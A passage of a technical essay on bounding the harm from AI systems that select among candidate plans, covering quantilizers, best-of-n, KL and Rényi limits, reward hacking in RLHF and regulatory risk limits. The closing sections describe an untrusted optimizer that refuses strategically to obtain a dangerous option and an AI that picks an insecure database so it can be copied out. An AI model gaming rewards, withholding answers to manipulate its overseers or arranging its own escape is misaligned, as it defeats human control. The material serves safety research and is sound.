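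Suppose three theories, with weights of 70%, 25% and 5%, put the chance that a plan cracks a pipe at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 100 respectively. With α at 10%, the first two are credible and the estimate is 1 in 500. With α at 4%, the third becomes credible and the estimate rises to 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is less than δ times the true theory's initial weight, the true theory always remains credible and the estimate is never too low, with probability at least 1 − δ.

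If the estimates really are never too low, every plan that passes has at most a probability C of causing harm, and no amount of selection among those plans can push the rate above C. With C at or below τ, the company would need no selection budget. It needs one for the plans that pass by mistake. Let e be the probability that a plan drawn from the filtered distribution has a true harm probability above C. Selection can multiply e by at most 2^b, so the harm rate is at most C + 2^b e, and the budget is

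b ≤ log2((τ − C)/e).

With τ at 1 in 10,000, C at half of that and e at one in a million, this gives 5.64 bits.

Bengio and colleagues tested the filter in a simulated game with ten possible actions. An agent earned rewards for its actions, but a reward above a certain level caused an explosion and ended the game. Each game lasted at most 25 steps, and they ran 10,000 games for each setting. With α close to 1, the filter seldom rejected anything and explosions were frequent. Explosions became rare with α close to 0, but the agent earned little reward because the filter rejected almost every action. Even a filter given the true probabilities allowed many explosions with C at 0.1, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives about a 93% chance of an explosion during the game.

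The proven guarantee would be hard to use at the rates in a selection budget. The true theory in the game started with a weight of 1/1,024, so for a δ of 1 in 10,000, α would have to be below about 1 in 10 million, which is so small that the filter can be expected to reject nearly everything. In practice, the company would have to measure how often its filter fails on harmful plans. In the game, filters with a large α overestimated the risk of most actions but usually underestimated it for actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, so their accuracy over all actions would have given a misleadingly low value of m.

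A filter's estimates may also be unreliable for very unusual plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the probability of harm given a scenario is undefined when the scenario's own probability is effectively zero, and suggests that a guardrail reject such cases too. Rejecting them increases r slightly but should reduce m.

Bengio and colleagues raise the open problem that the agent proposing the actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. Selection from a fixed base distribution limits the effect of such loopholes, since b bits make the missed plans at most 2^b times as likely. But if developers train the agent on which of its plans pass, the base distribution changes, and the old values of p and m no longer apply.

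A newer form of the rule compares the risk of an output with the risk of doing nothing. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have the guardrail withhold an output if its predicted log-odds of harm exceed those of abstaining by more than a threshold. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so for a rare harm the difference in log-odds is close to the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Suppose the pumps' existing schedule has a 1 in 10,000 chance of cracking a pipe tonight. A threshold of log(2) would pass new plans with a chance of up to about 2 in 10,000. If the company tolerates 1 in 1,000, it could set the threshold as high as about log(10), but selection could then use up the whole tolerated rate, leaving no margin for the guardrail's misjudgments.

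## Choosing the tolerated harm rate for one decision

The water company's tolerance of 1 in 1,000 applies to a single plan. If the company adopts a new plan every night, and each carries that risk independently of the others, the chance of contaminating the water at least once is about 31% in a year and 97% in ten years. A company will more often start from a total, such as a 1% chance of contamination in a year, and then have to work out the tolerance for each plan.

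### Dividing a total among decisions

Let T be the highest acceptable chance of at least one harm over N decisions. If each decision causes harm with probability τ, independently of the rest, then all N pass without harm with probability (1 − τ)^N. Setting 1 − (1 − τ)^N equal to T and solving for τ gives

τ = 1 − (1 − T)^(1/N).

When T is small, the exact per-decision rate is very close to T/N. For a 1% total over 365 plans, the exact formula gives 2.75 in 100,000 and T/N gives 2.74 in 100,000. Even with T at 50%, using T/N lowers the selection budget by only about half a bit.

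Independence is hard to justify, because one mistaken belief about a valve could make many plans harmful. The union bound doesn't require independence. Under this bound, the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. The sum counts a year with two contaminated nights twice, so it can be too high but never too low. If each plan's chance of harm is at most T/N, the total is at most T, however the harms are related. The exact formula doesn't guarantee this. For two plans and a total of 1%, it allows each plan 0.5013%, and if the two harms never happened together, the total would be 1.0025%. The excess is tiny, but T/N is both safer and simpler.

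The sum covers only harms that a single decision causes by itself, so it would leave out the harm from three plans that each lower a reservoir a little and together empty it.

The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to no more than T. Suppose the engineer's contamination rates are 1 in 1,000 on storm nights and 1 in 100,000 on other nights, and a year has four storm nights. If a 1% total is split equally, the risk from even an unselected plan on a storm night is about 36 times that night's share. The company could instead give each storm night a share of 1 in 1,000, which is enough for an unselected plan. The four storm nights would then use 0.4% of the total, and the remaining 0.6% would allow about 0.73 bits of selection on each of the other 361 nights.

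### How growth in use shrinks the budget

Replacing τ with T/N in the formula for the budget gives

b ≤ log2(T/(N p)).

Without selection, the base distribution would cause an average of N p harms over the whole period. The system can use the score only if N p is below T.

Suppose a supplier sells its planning system to 1,140 water companies, and each asks for a new plan every hour for ten years, for a total of about 10^8 plans. If the supplier accepts a 1% chance of at least one contamination over the system's lifetime, the tolerated harm rate per plan, τ, is about 10^-10. A base rate of 10^-12 leaves a selection budget of 6.64 bits. A base rate of 10^-9 leaves none, because unselected plans would already cause 0.1 contaminations on average, ten times the tolerance.

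| Decisions over the lifetime (N) | Tolerated rate per decision (τ) | Budget in bits if p is 10^-12 | Budget in bits if p is 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 10^-7 | 16.61 | 6.64 |
| 10^8 | 10^-10 | 6.64 | −3.32 |
| 10^9 | 10^-11 | 3.32 | −6.64 |
| 10^10 | 10^-12 | 0 | −9.97 |

Each tenfold growth in use reduces the budget by 3.32 bits. The top row roughly describes a single water company, which could use 6.64 bits at a base rate that leaves the supplier with no budget. The budgets differ depending on whose tolerance T represents. If every town accepts a 1% chance of contamination for itself, each can have the larger budget, but the supplier should then be prepared for contamination in as many as eleven of its 1,140 towns.

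The supplier also has to forecast N, and a popular product may outgrow the forecast. If the system has no planned end date, the supplier can allot half of T to the first year, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third, and so on. These allotments never add up to more than T, but the per-decision budget falls by one bit every year even if use stays constant.

### What counts as one decision

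An AI system's work can be divided in several ways. Suppose a weekly pumping plan consists of seven answers, one for each night. Each answer includes ten tool calls (commands to other software, here the pump controls), and each call takes 50 tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model writes one at a time). The supplier accepts a 1% total risk of harm over a million weekly plans, and one unselected plan in 10^10 causes harm. The figures below assume that harm is spread evenly over the parts of a plan.

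| Unit | N | p | τ | Budget per unit | Selection over a whole week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 10^6 | 10^-10 | 10^-8 | 6.64 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Answer | 7 × 10^6 | 1.4 × 10^-11 | 1.4 × 10^-9 | 6.64 bits | 46.5 bits |
| Tool call | 7 × 10^7 | 1.4 × 10^-12 | 1.4 × 10^-10 | 6.64 bits | 465 bits |
| Token | 3.5 × 10^9 | 2.9 × 10^-14 | 2.9 × 10^-12 | 6.64 bits | 23,253 bits |

A smaller unit raises N and lowers p and τ by the same factor, so the budget per unit stays the same, but the system gets that budget many more times. With the tool call as the unit, the system can use 465 bits in a week. This is sound only if every harm comes from a single call and p holds in any situation the earlier calls produce. If a harm needs a particular combination of all 70 calls, selecting at every call could make that combination up to 2^465 times as likely.

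The unit of decision should be the smallest thing that can cause the harm by itself. One command that slams a valve shut can cause a pressure surge that cracks a pipe, so the tool call may be the right unit for surges. Contamination from low pressure depends on the combined effect of a night's commands, so its unit is at least the whole answer. A single token is almost never the right unit, because a dangerous command takes many tokens to write.

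Mixing units is an easy mistake. If the supplier measured p per tool call but calculated τ per plan, the budget would be log2(70) ≈ 6.13 bits too high.

The supplier also can't gain much by redefining its decisions. Replacing seven nightly plans with one weekly plan raises τ sevenfold, which would add 2.81 bits to the budget if the base harm rate stayed the same. But a weekly plan contains seven nights of pumping, so it may be seven times as likely to cause harm, which would cancel the gain.

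### Sharing a tolerance among hazards and systems

A total may also have to be divided among several hazards. Aviation's best-known limit, one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour, was set this way. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), British regulators working on the Concorde in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that hazards in the aircraft's systems caused 10% of these, so they set a limit of 10^-7 per hour for the systems. Checking every hazard against a combined limit proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and allowed each one 10^-9 per hour.

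Applying the same steps to a selection budget would reduce it by 3.32 bits for the 10% share and 6.64 bits for the hundredfold split. The estimates behind the FAA's figure were rough, but the agency has kept it because aircraft designed under its combined guidance have been acceptably safe in service.

Makers of industrial controls add up risks in the same way. Under Schneider Electric's technical guide *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure*, engineers add the failure rates of all parts of a safety function, and the sum must stay within the limit for the whole function.

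Dividing a tolerated harm rate among several AI systems requires someone with authority over all of them. If a region accepts a total harm rate of 1% from the four systems that run its water supply, an equal split gives each system 0.25% and reduces its selection budget by two bits. If each system's supplier claims the full 1% instead, the region's risk could reach 4%.

### Limits that regulators already use

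The FAA sets lower probability limits for more severe failures. A catastrophic failure condition, which would normally destroy the aircraft and kill several people, should have an average probability on the order of 10^-9 or less per flight hour. The limit is 10^-7 for hazardous conditions, which may kill or seriously injure a few people, and 10^-5 for major ones. For the two strictest categories, the guidance allows "on the order of" to include a factor of three, which is 1.58 bits in a selection budget.

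IEC 61508, an international standard for automatic protection systems, has four safety integrity levels. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows between 10^-6 and 10^-5 dangerous failures per hour, and level 4 between 10^-9 and 10^-8. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the standard limits the chance that it fails when needed, to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 at level 2. This second limit corresponds to the share of harmful plans that a filter misses, not to τ, because a shutdown is needed only when something has already gone wrong.

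Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) states its limits per year. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* sets the highest tolerable risk of death at 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public exposed to a hazard in the wider interest of society, a tenth of the limit for workers. It treats an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based this second limit on the risk from industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

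These figures look very different, but they come closer together when converted for a system that makes one decision a minute.

| Limit | As stated | Per decision, at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, one catastrophic failure condition | 10^-9 per flight hour | 1.7 × 10^-11 |
| IEC 61508, upper end of level 4 | 10^-8 per hour | 1.7 × 10^-10 |
| HSE, death of a given member of the public | 10^-4 per year | 1.9 × 10^-10 |
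| HSE, accident killing 50 or more | 2 × 10^-4 per year | 3.8 × 10^-10 |

A limit on one person's risk can be misleading if a single event threatens many people. Suppose contamination would give each of a town's 100,000 residents a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The individual limit would permit one contamination every ten years, although each would kill about 100 people. The limit for events that kill 50 or more people is 500 times stricter and allows each nightly plan a risk of about 1 in 1.8 million. An engineer whose plans contaminate the water 1 time in 100,000 would be at about 18 times this limit before any selection. A water company could use this limit only by analogy, since HSE warns that it applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit risks such as a burst dam.

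The limits are also ceilings, and HSE says they "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. According to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, an operator below the ceiling must still reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. A selection budget is also a ceiling, so a company need not use all of it.

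### What AI developers and their regulators specify

Most developers of the strongest AI systems do not state a tolerated probability of harm. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of performance that trigger particular safeguards. These thresholds use capability as a proxy for risk and do not specify how likely or severe the harm would be. The paper contrasts this with Britain's nuclear industry, where a risk of death above 10^-4 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 10^-6 is broadly acceptable.

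*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework, recognisable from its wording as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, at 0% for giving a probability and a severity for every risk. The framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gives no probability for any specific risk. Its "Critical" threshold refers to capabilities with a "meaningful risk" of a new kind of threat. One reader might take "meaningful risk" to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 10,000, a difference of 9.97 bits.

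Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities. They may add risk estimates, but the code does not set a probability.

Research on thresholds has concentrated on how to choose them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that many stakeholders deliberate and that thresholds include a margin for uncertain estimates. It also points out that capability thresholds can imply a tolerance for risk. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to set the criteria for risk. These could take the form of a societal risk curve, which limits how often each year harms of a given size may occur. The Safeguarded AI programme set aside funding in its founding thesis for two to four teams of social scientists to develop ways for affected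 groups to agree on acceptable risks. These proposals describe who should choose T, but none gives a value that a developer could put into the formula.

### Whether such small probabilities can be checked

A numerical tolerance makes a developer's choice visible, so other people can object to it, compare it with the limits for aircraft or chemical plants, and work out how a tenfold increase in use would affect it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that requiring quantitative assessments lets society mandate a clear level of safety. They give the example of bridges built in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade. A better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This example supports the need for better theory more than the need for a numerical limit, since a limit alone would not have kept the early bridges standing.

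Critics can find support in the industries that use numerical limits. The software company itemis explains in its glossary entry on IEC 61508 that the standard's failure rates apply to random hardware faults. Nobody can meaningfully assign probabilities to mistakes in a specification or in software, it says, so the standard also includes requirements for how engineers develop the system. The FAA considers it infeasible to quantify errors by crews and mechanics. It excludes some evacuation equipment from its probability rules because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds, and requires particular design features instead. Even a calculated probability of 10^-9 is not enough for a catastrophic failure condition to pass if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

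The objection about software applies only partly to a quantilizer. A quantilizer chooses randomly by design, so each request has a definite chance of producing a harmful plan, even if nobody knows that chance. The company chooses τ, so it has to check p, which must be extremely small for widely used systems.

Testing alone can seldom show that a base rate is that low. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a million miles of driving without an intervention would show that a self-driving car's failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, since a car with exactly that rate would pass the test 37% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1 in N takes about 3N trials without a failure, so a base rate below 10^-10 would need about 3 × 10^10 harmless plans. A computer that wrote 1,000 plans a second could produce them in about a year, but someone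 would have to judge every plan. The result would also hold only under the conditions of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note, for example, that other drivers might become more aggressive around self-driving cars after getting used to them.

Aviation engineers reach such small numbers by combining larger ones. The FAA generally does not accept a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, so a disaster normally requires several failures together, and engineers can estimate the rate of each. A water company can similarly combine the base rate of harmful plans with the rate at which a filter misses them. If about 300,000 plans were all harmless, that would support a base rate of 1 in 100,000, and a filter that caught all of 300 harmful plans would probably miss no more than 1%. Together, these suggest a rate of about one in 10 million among plans that pass, which would take 30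 million plans to show directly. This estimate requires the 300 harmful plans to resemble those that the base distribution produces. The company could multiply the miss rates of two filters only if the filters failed independently, an assumption the FAA expects engineers to investigate for aircraft parts.

A company can avoid estimating p by stating its tolerance relative to a baseline. If it accepts at most twice the harm rate of its engineers' plans, and those plans are the base distribution, the budget is one bit whatever p is. Some AI developers already judge risk by comparison, but according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they use inconsistent baselines. If a developer compares each new system with the previous one rather than with a fixed baseline, and lets the harm rate double at each release, the tenth release could have a harm rate 1,024 times the original baseline.

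## How different selection methods use the budget

Picking at random from the top 1% of plans requires knowing the cut-off score, but nobody has a ranked list of every plan an engineer might write. Most systems therefore draw some candidates from the base distribution and choose among them. Each method has its own maximum probability ratio, which determines how many bits of the budget it uses.

### Drawing candidates and choosing one

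A quantilizer can estimate its cut-off from a sample. Suppose the water company scores 100,000 plans and notes the score that the best 1,000 reach. The system then draws new plans until one reaches that score, which takes about 100 draws on average. Its maximum ratio is 1 divided by the true share of all plans that reach the cut-off. With a sample this large, that share is typically within about 3% (in relative terms) of the 1% target, an error of about 0.05 bits. With a sample of only 1,000 plans, the cut-off would be the tenth-best score, and there is about an 8% chance that fewer than 0.6% of all plans would reach it, in which case the system would exceed its 6.64-bit budget by more than 0.7 bits.

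Best-of-n draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score, so it needs no cut-off. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probabilities when no two actions tie. Let F(a) be the chance that a random draw scores no higher than action a, and F⁻(a) the chance that it scores lower. Best-of-n then takes a with probability F(a)^n − F⁻(a)^n, because all n candidates must score no higher than a and at least one must be a. In the earlier four-plan example, best-of-5 takes the top plan with probability 1 − 0.95^5, or 22.6%, about 4.5 times its original 5%.

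The ratio can never exceed n. The system can take an action only if at least one of the n draws produced it, and by the union bound the chance of that is at most n P(a). Best-of-n therefore uses at most log2(n) bits. Similarly, the selected plan can be harmful only if at least one candidate is, so with independent draws the harm probability is at most

1 − (1 − p)^n,

and it reaches this value when harmful candidates always win. For rare harms this is almost the same as np. With p at 1 in 100,000, best-of-100 allows a harm rate just under 1 in 1,000, which is the company's tolerance. For a harm with a base rate of 1%, best-of-100 allows 63%, while the cruder limit is 100%.

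This argument doesn't depend on the score, so it holds however the system breaks ties. It requires every candidate to come from the base distribution, so it doesn't cover a language model that revises its earlier candidates. The limit is also based on the total number of draws, including duplicates. If the system discarded duplicates and kept drawing until it had four different plans, it would always end up with all four of the engineer's plans and choose the best. That would multiply the best plan's probability by 20 instead of by at most 4.

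A compromise is to draw n candidates and pick at random from the top k. Each candidate then has at most a 1/k chance of selection, so the maximum ratio is n/k. Picking from the top 10 of 1,000 has the same limit as best-of-100 but comes closer to a true quantilizer. In a large distribution without ties, a quantilizer with a budget of 6.64 bits picks a plan that beats 99.5% of ordinary plans on average. The figure is 99.45% for the top 10 of 1,000 and 99.01% for best-of-100. To score higher than best-of-100 this way, the company has to generate ten times as many candidates.

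### Softer ways to favour high scores

Soft best-of-n also draws n candidates, but gives each a chance of selection proportional to e^(λ × score). The setting λ controls how strongly the method favours high scores. At λ = 0 the system ignores the score, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If scores can differ by at most R, the maximum ratio is at most

n / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−λR)).

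*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives the logarithm of this expression as a limit on KL divergence, which is an average. The proof applies the limit to each response separately, so it also limits the maximum ratio. Even a candidate with the best possible score competes with n − 1 others, each with at least e^(−λR) times its weight. With n = 100 and λR = 2, the maximum ratio is at most 6.9, or 2.8 bits, compared with 6.64 bits for best-of-100.

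Aminian and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, using a second model to choose among its responses and a third to evaluate the results. When the second model was inaccurate at rating quality, the chosen responses got worse as n became large, and soft selection reduced this decline.

Exponential reweighting applies the same weights to the whole base distribution instead of a sample, so Q(a) is proportional to P(a) e^(λ × score). The ratio Q(a)/P(a) is at most e^(λR), or 1.44 λR bits. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that soft best-of-n approaches this distribution as n grows. If the score has no upper limit, R is infinite and the ratio has no guaranteed maximum, whereas the ratio for soft best-of-n still cannot exceed n.

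The table shows how the water company could use its budget of 6.64 bits with each method.

| Method | Maximum ratio, at most | Bits, at most | Setting for 6.64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick from the top fraction q | 1/q | log2(1/q) | q = 1% |
| Best-of-n | n | log2(n) | n = 100 |
| Random pick from the top k of n | n/k | log2(n/k) | Top 10 of 1,000 |
| Soft best-of-n | n/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−λR)) | log2 of that ratio | n = 1,000, λR = 4.7 |
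| Exponential reweighting | e^(λR) | 1.44 λR | λR = 4.6 |

Some methods gain more than others from the same limit. If no plan in the four-plan example may become more than five times as likely, the quantilizer saves £55,000 on average. Picking from the top two of ten saves about £49,700, best-of-5 about £46,700, and exponential reweighting about £40,600. This is consistent with Taylor's proof that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score for a given maximum ratio.

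### When scoring a candidate means carrying it out

These limits hold only if scoring is harmless. If the company scores n plans by running them on the real network, the chance that at least one trial causes harm is 1 − (1 − p)^n, even if the selection rule always rejects harmful plans.

Picking from the top 10 of 1,000 plans has a maximum ratio of 100, which fits the company's budget, but trying out all 1,000 plans exposes the town to nearly 1,000 times the base harm rate, which is 3.32 bits over budget. An AI coding agent that tests ten candidate programs on a live server has the same problem, because each test can cause harm. Running the tests in a simulation or an isolated copy of the server avoids this, as long as nothing in the test can affect the real system.

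### Why a limit on KL divergence is a different budget

AI researchers usually measure selection by KL divergence, the average of the logarithm of the probability ratio over the actions that the system selects:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(a) log2(Q(a)/P(a)).

When a quantilizer's kept actions fill the top fraction exactly, they all have the same ratio, so the average log ratio (the KL divergence) equals the maximum. For best-of-n, the average is lower than the maximum. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most log(n) − (n − 1)/n nats, where one nat is 1.44 bits. For n = 1,024, this bound is 10 − 1.44 = 8.56 bits, but the maximum can be as high as 10 bits. A company with a budget of 8.56 bits that checked only the KL divergence would therefore accept best-of-1,024, which could cause harm at 2.7 times the tolerated rate.

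This formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, although earlier papers treated it as the exact value. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. Best-of-n can at most make the better output certain, so the KL divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

The gap is much wider for an arbitrary selection rule. Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes KL divergence, shows how it arises. Its order, α, determines how much weight the largest ratios receive. As Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, set out, the divergence never decreases as the order rises. It approaches KL divergence as the order approaches 1, and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the maximum ratio. At order 2 it is

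D2(Q‖P) = log2 Σ Q(a)²/P(a).

Suppose the base harm rate is 10^-9 and a selection rule must stay within 10 bits by one of these measures. Let x be the probability of harm after selection.

If the limit applies to the maximum ratio, then x is at most 2^10 × 10^-9, or about 10^-6.

If the budget applies to the order-2 divergence, the sum of Q(a)²/P(a) can be at most 1,024. For a given x, the harmful actions add the least to this sum, x²/p, when the rule multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor, x/p. So x²/p is at most 1,024, and x is at most the square root of 1,024 × 10^-9, or about 10^-3.

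If the limit applies to KL divergence, raising all harmful actions by the same factor again uses the fewest bits, and likewise for the harmless ones. The total is

x log2(x/p) + (1 − x) log2((1 − x)/(1 − p)).

When x is 36.6%, the first term is about 10.4 bits and the second about −0.4 bits, so together they reach the 10-bit limit. The harm is then 366 million times as likely as at the base rate, a log ratio of 28.4 bits. But the rule takes a harmful action only 36.6% of the time, so the average stays at 10 bits.

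The same equations show how strict each limit would have to be to keep the harm rate at one in a million.

| Quantity limited | Highest harm rate with a 10-bit limit | Limit needed for a harm rate of 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum ratio | About 10^-6 | 9.97 bits |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | About 10^-3 | 0.0014 bits |
| KL divergence | About 37% | 0.0000085 bits |

A KL limit therefore guarantees a low harm rate only if it allows almost no selection. If the limit is instead b bits of Rényi divergence of order α, for any α above 1, the harm rate after selection is at most (2^b p)^((α − 1)/α), where p is the base harm rate. In this example, a 10-bit limit at order 10 would allow a harm rate of about 4 in a million, so a high finite order gives nearly as strong a guarantee as limiting the maximum ratio.

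Average costs need even more care. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, use a standard formula for the worst average over all distributions within a given KL divergence of a known one. Applied to a cost c and a limit of δ in natural units, the highest possible average cost is the smallest value, over all positive t, of

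t log E_P[e^(c/t)] + tδ.

If very large costs are not rare enough, the average of e^(c/t) is infinite for every t, and the KL limit does not bound the average cost. A limit on the maximum ratio would still keep the average cost at or below 2^b times its base level.

### KL limits in training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They often add a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model to discourage large changes. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same objective for training on rewards that a program can check, such as correct answers.

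The ideal result of this training is exponential reweighting, with λ equal to 1 divided by the penalty strength. If scores ranged from 0 to 1 and the penalty strength were 0.2, the ideal model would use at most 7.2 bits. Real training only approximates this ideal. Developers can measure the trained model's average divergence, but a few responses can have a very high ratio even when the average is low.

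In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the score as the sum of a response's true usefulness and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of very large values falls more slowly than exponentially. They prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and usefulness is not, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence close to zero, while being no more useful than the original model.

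Suppose the chance that a base model's response scores above t is 1/t², for t of at least 1, so the average score is 2. The base model then scores above a million with probability 10^-12. A trained model that does so once in 10,000 responses has an average score of about 202, but its KL divergence from the base model is only 0.0025 bits. The other 9,999 responses are no better than before. The maximum ratio of trained to base probability is 100 million, or 26.6 bits, so a limit below that would have ruled this model out.

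Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is light-tailed and independent of usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can make the model as useful as desired. They also studied a rule that picks at random from everything above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of usefulness and sufficiently heavy-tailed, the selected responses become no more useful than average as the threshold rises. A quantilizer's limit on harm would still hold then, but the company would gain little from the bits it used.

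Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails, though the results for random text were less clear. A computer search for high-scoring nonsense found no example worth exploiting. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 and added about 19 bits of KL divergence. But they doubt that errors are independent of usefulness in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked.

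A different weakness appears when the original model only imitates the people its developers trust. Suppose an engineer would never open a certain valve, but a model trained on the engineer's plans opens it once in a million plans. A system that copies the model exactly has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the engineer. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an ideal Bayesian imitator makes this problem worse in unfamiliar situations. The imitator cannot rule out simple behaviours that it has never had a chance to observe, and training for reward can amplify them. Some policies then earn a nearly maximal score with only a small KL divergence from the imitator, and the upper bound on that divergence does not depend on how much data the imitator has learned from.

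Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with a KL penalty and found that it exploited simple behaviours in this way, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. Limiting the maximum ratio instead of the KL divergence would only partly help, because the imitator's uncertainty also raises p. The company would have to measure the base harm rate on the imitator's own plans, including plans for unfamiliar situations, because the engineer's safety record could be much better than the imitator's. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but say it cannot be tested yet because nobody has a practical version.

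Zhang and colleagues propose penalizing a higher-order Rényi divergence instead. They prove that this keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards where a KL limit can fail to do so. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with text designed to fool the reward model, the higher-order penalties kept the score closer to true quality than a KL penalty did. This is a step towards a selection budget, since bounding a divergence of any order above 1 gives the limit on harm derived earlier. The penalty still has to be strong enough to keep the divergence within the budget.

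Other researchers change the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the estimated probability that people would prefer a response to a reference response. This probability cannot exceed 1, so the reward has an upper bound. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that it can create new errors. For example, a trading system whose reward had a fixed minimum would have no incentive to avoid enormous losses.

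Some newer methods drop the KL penalty. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) finds it unnecessary when the reward model is designed to score unfamiliar responses conservatively. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead penalizes steep gradients during training, which worked better than a KL penalty in most of its tests. These experiments measured the average quality of responses, which would hardly change if a one-in-a-billion harm became a thousand times as likely. Without a known maximum ratio, a developer would have to treat the trained model as a new base distribution and measure its harm rate directly.

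### An optimizer that nobody trusts

The company may not know which rule its system follows. For example, it might have a powerful optimizer that finds excellent plans but could have aims of its own. If the company draws 100 plans from the base distribution and lets the optimizer choose one, the harm rate is still at most 100p, because the best-of-n limit holds even if the optimizer is looking for harmful plans. But this wastes most of the optimizer's ability to find good plans that random draws would almost never produce.

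Fischer proposes a way to use that ability in *How to safely use an optimizer*. The user sets a standard that an output must meet and restricts the optimizer to a random subset of all possible outputs. To define the subset, the user can randomly choose a hash function that gives each output a number from 1 to M, and allow only the outputs with one particular number. Nobody has to list the outputs, and the user can easily check that an answer has the right number and meets the standard.

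Suppose a million plans would meet the company's standard and ten of them are dangerous. With M at 10,000, each plan has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the subset. The chance that the subset contains a dangerous plan is therefore at most 10/10,000, or 1 in 1,000. The subset should contain about 100 satisfactory plans, and the chance that it contains none is at most 1%. The optimizer may pick any plan in the subset, because probably none of them is dangerous.

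The number of satisfactory plans in the subset corresponds to 2^b. Dangerous plans make up 1 in 100,000 of the satisfactory ones, so with a tolerated rate of 1 in 1,000, τ/p is 100. Giving the optimizer about 100 satisfactory plans to choose from therefore uses the full budget of 6.64 bits. If M were a million, only about one satisfactory plan would remain, leaving the optimizer almost no choice. Fischer notes that this amounts to picking at random from all satisfactory outputs, as a quantilizer does with a uniform base distribution. With other base distributions, each output's chance of inclusion must depend on its probability.

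Choosing M is difficult because the user has to know roughly how many outputs are satisfactory and how many of those are dangerous. Fischer expects far fewer to be dangerous, reasoning that a plan to take over the world is extremely hard to devise and so must be rare. The optimizer might also claim to have found nothing. Fischer warns that if the user responds by lowering M, an optimizer could keep refusing until the subset is large enough to contain a dangerous output. Keeping M fixed and choosing a new subset after each refusal also adds risk. In the company's example, 100 subsets would give up to about a 10% chance that at least one contained a dangerous plan, and the optimizer could keep refusing until it received that subset.

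In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, the writer Gwern objects that dangerous outputs may not be rare. A plan can be dangerous because of something it leaves out, and most computer systems are insecure unless someone works hard to secure them. Gwern imagines asking an AI for a plan to cure cancer. The plan needs a database, and two common products would work equally well, but one used to ship with a default password. If the AI always chooses that one and the user forgets to change the password, outsiders could soon copy the AI itself. Gwern argues that this outcome takes only one bit of selection.

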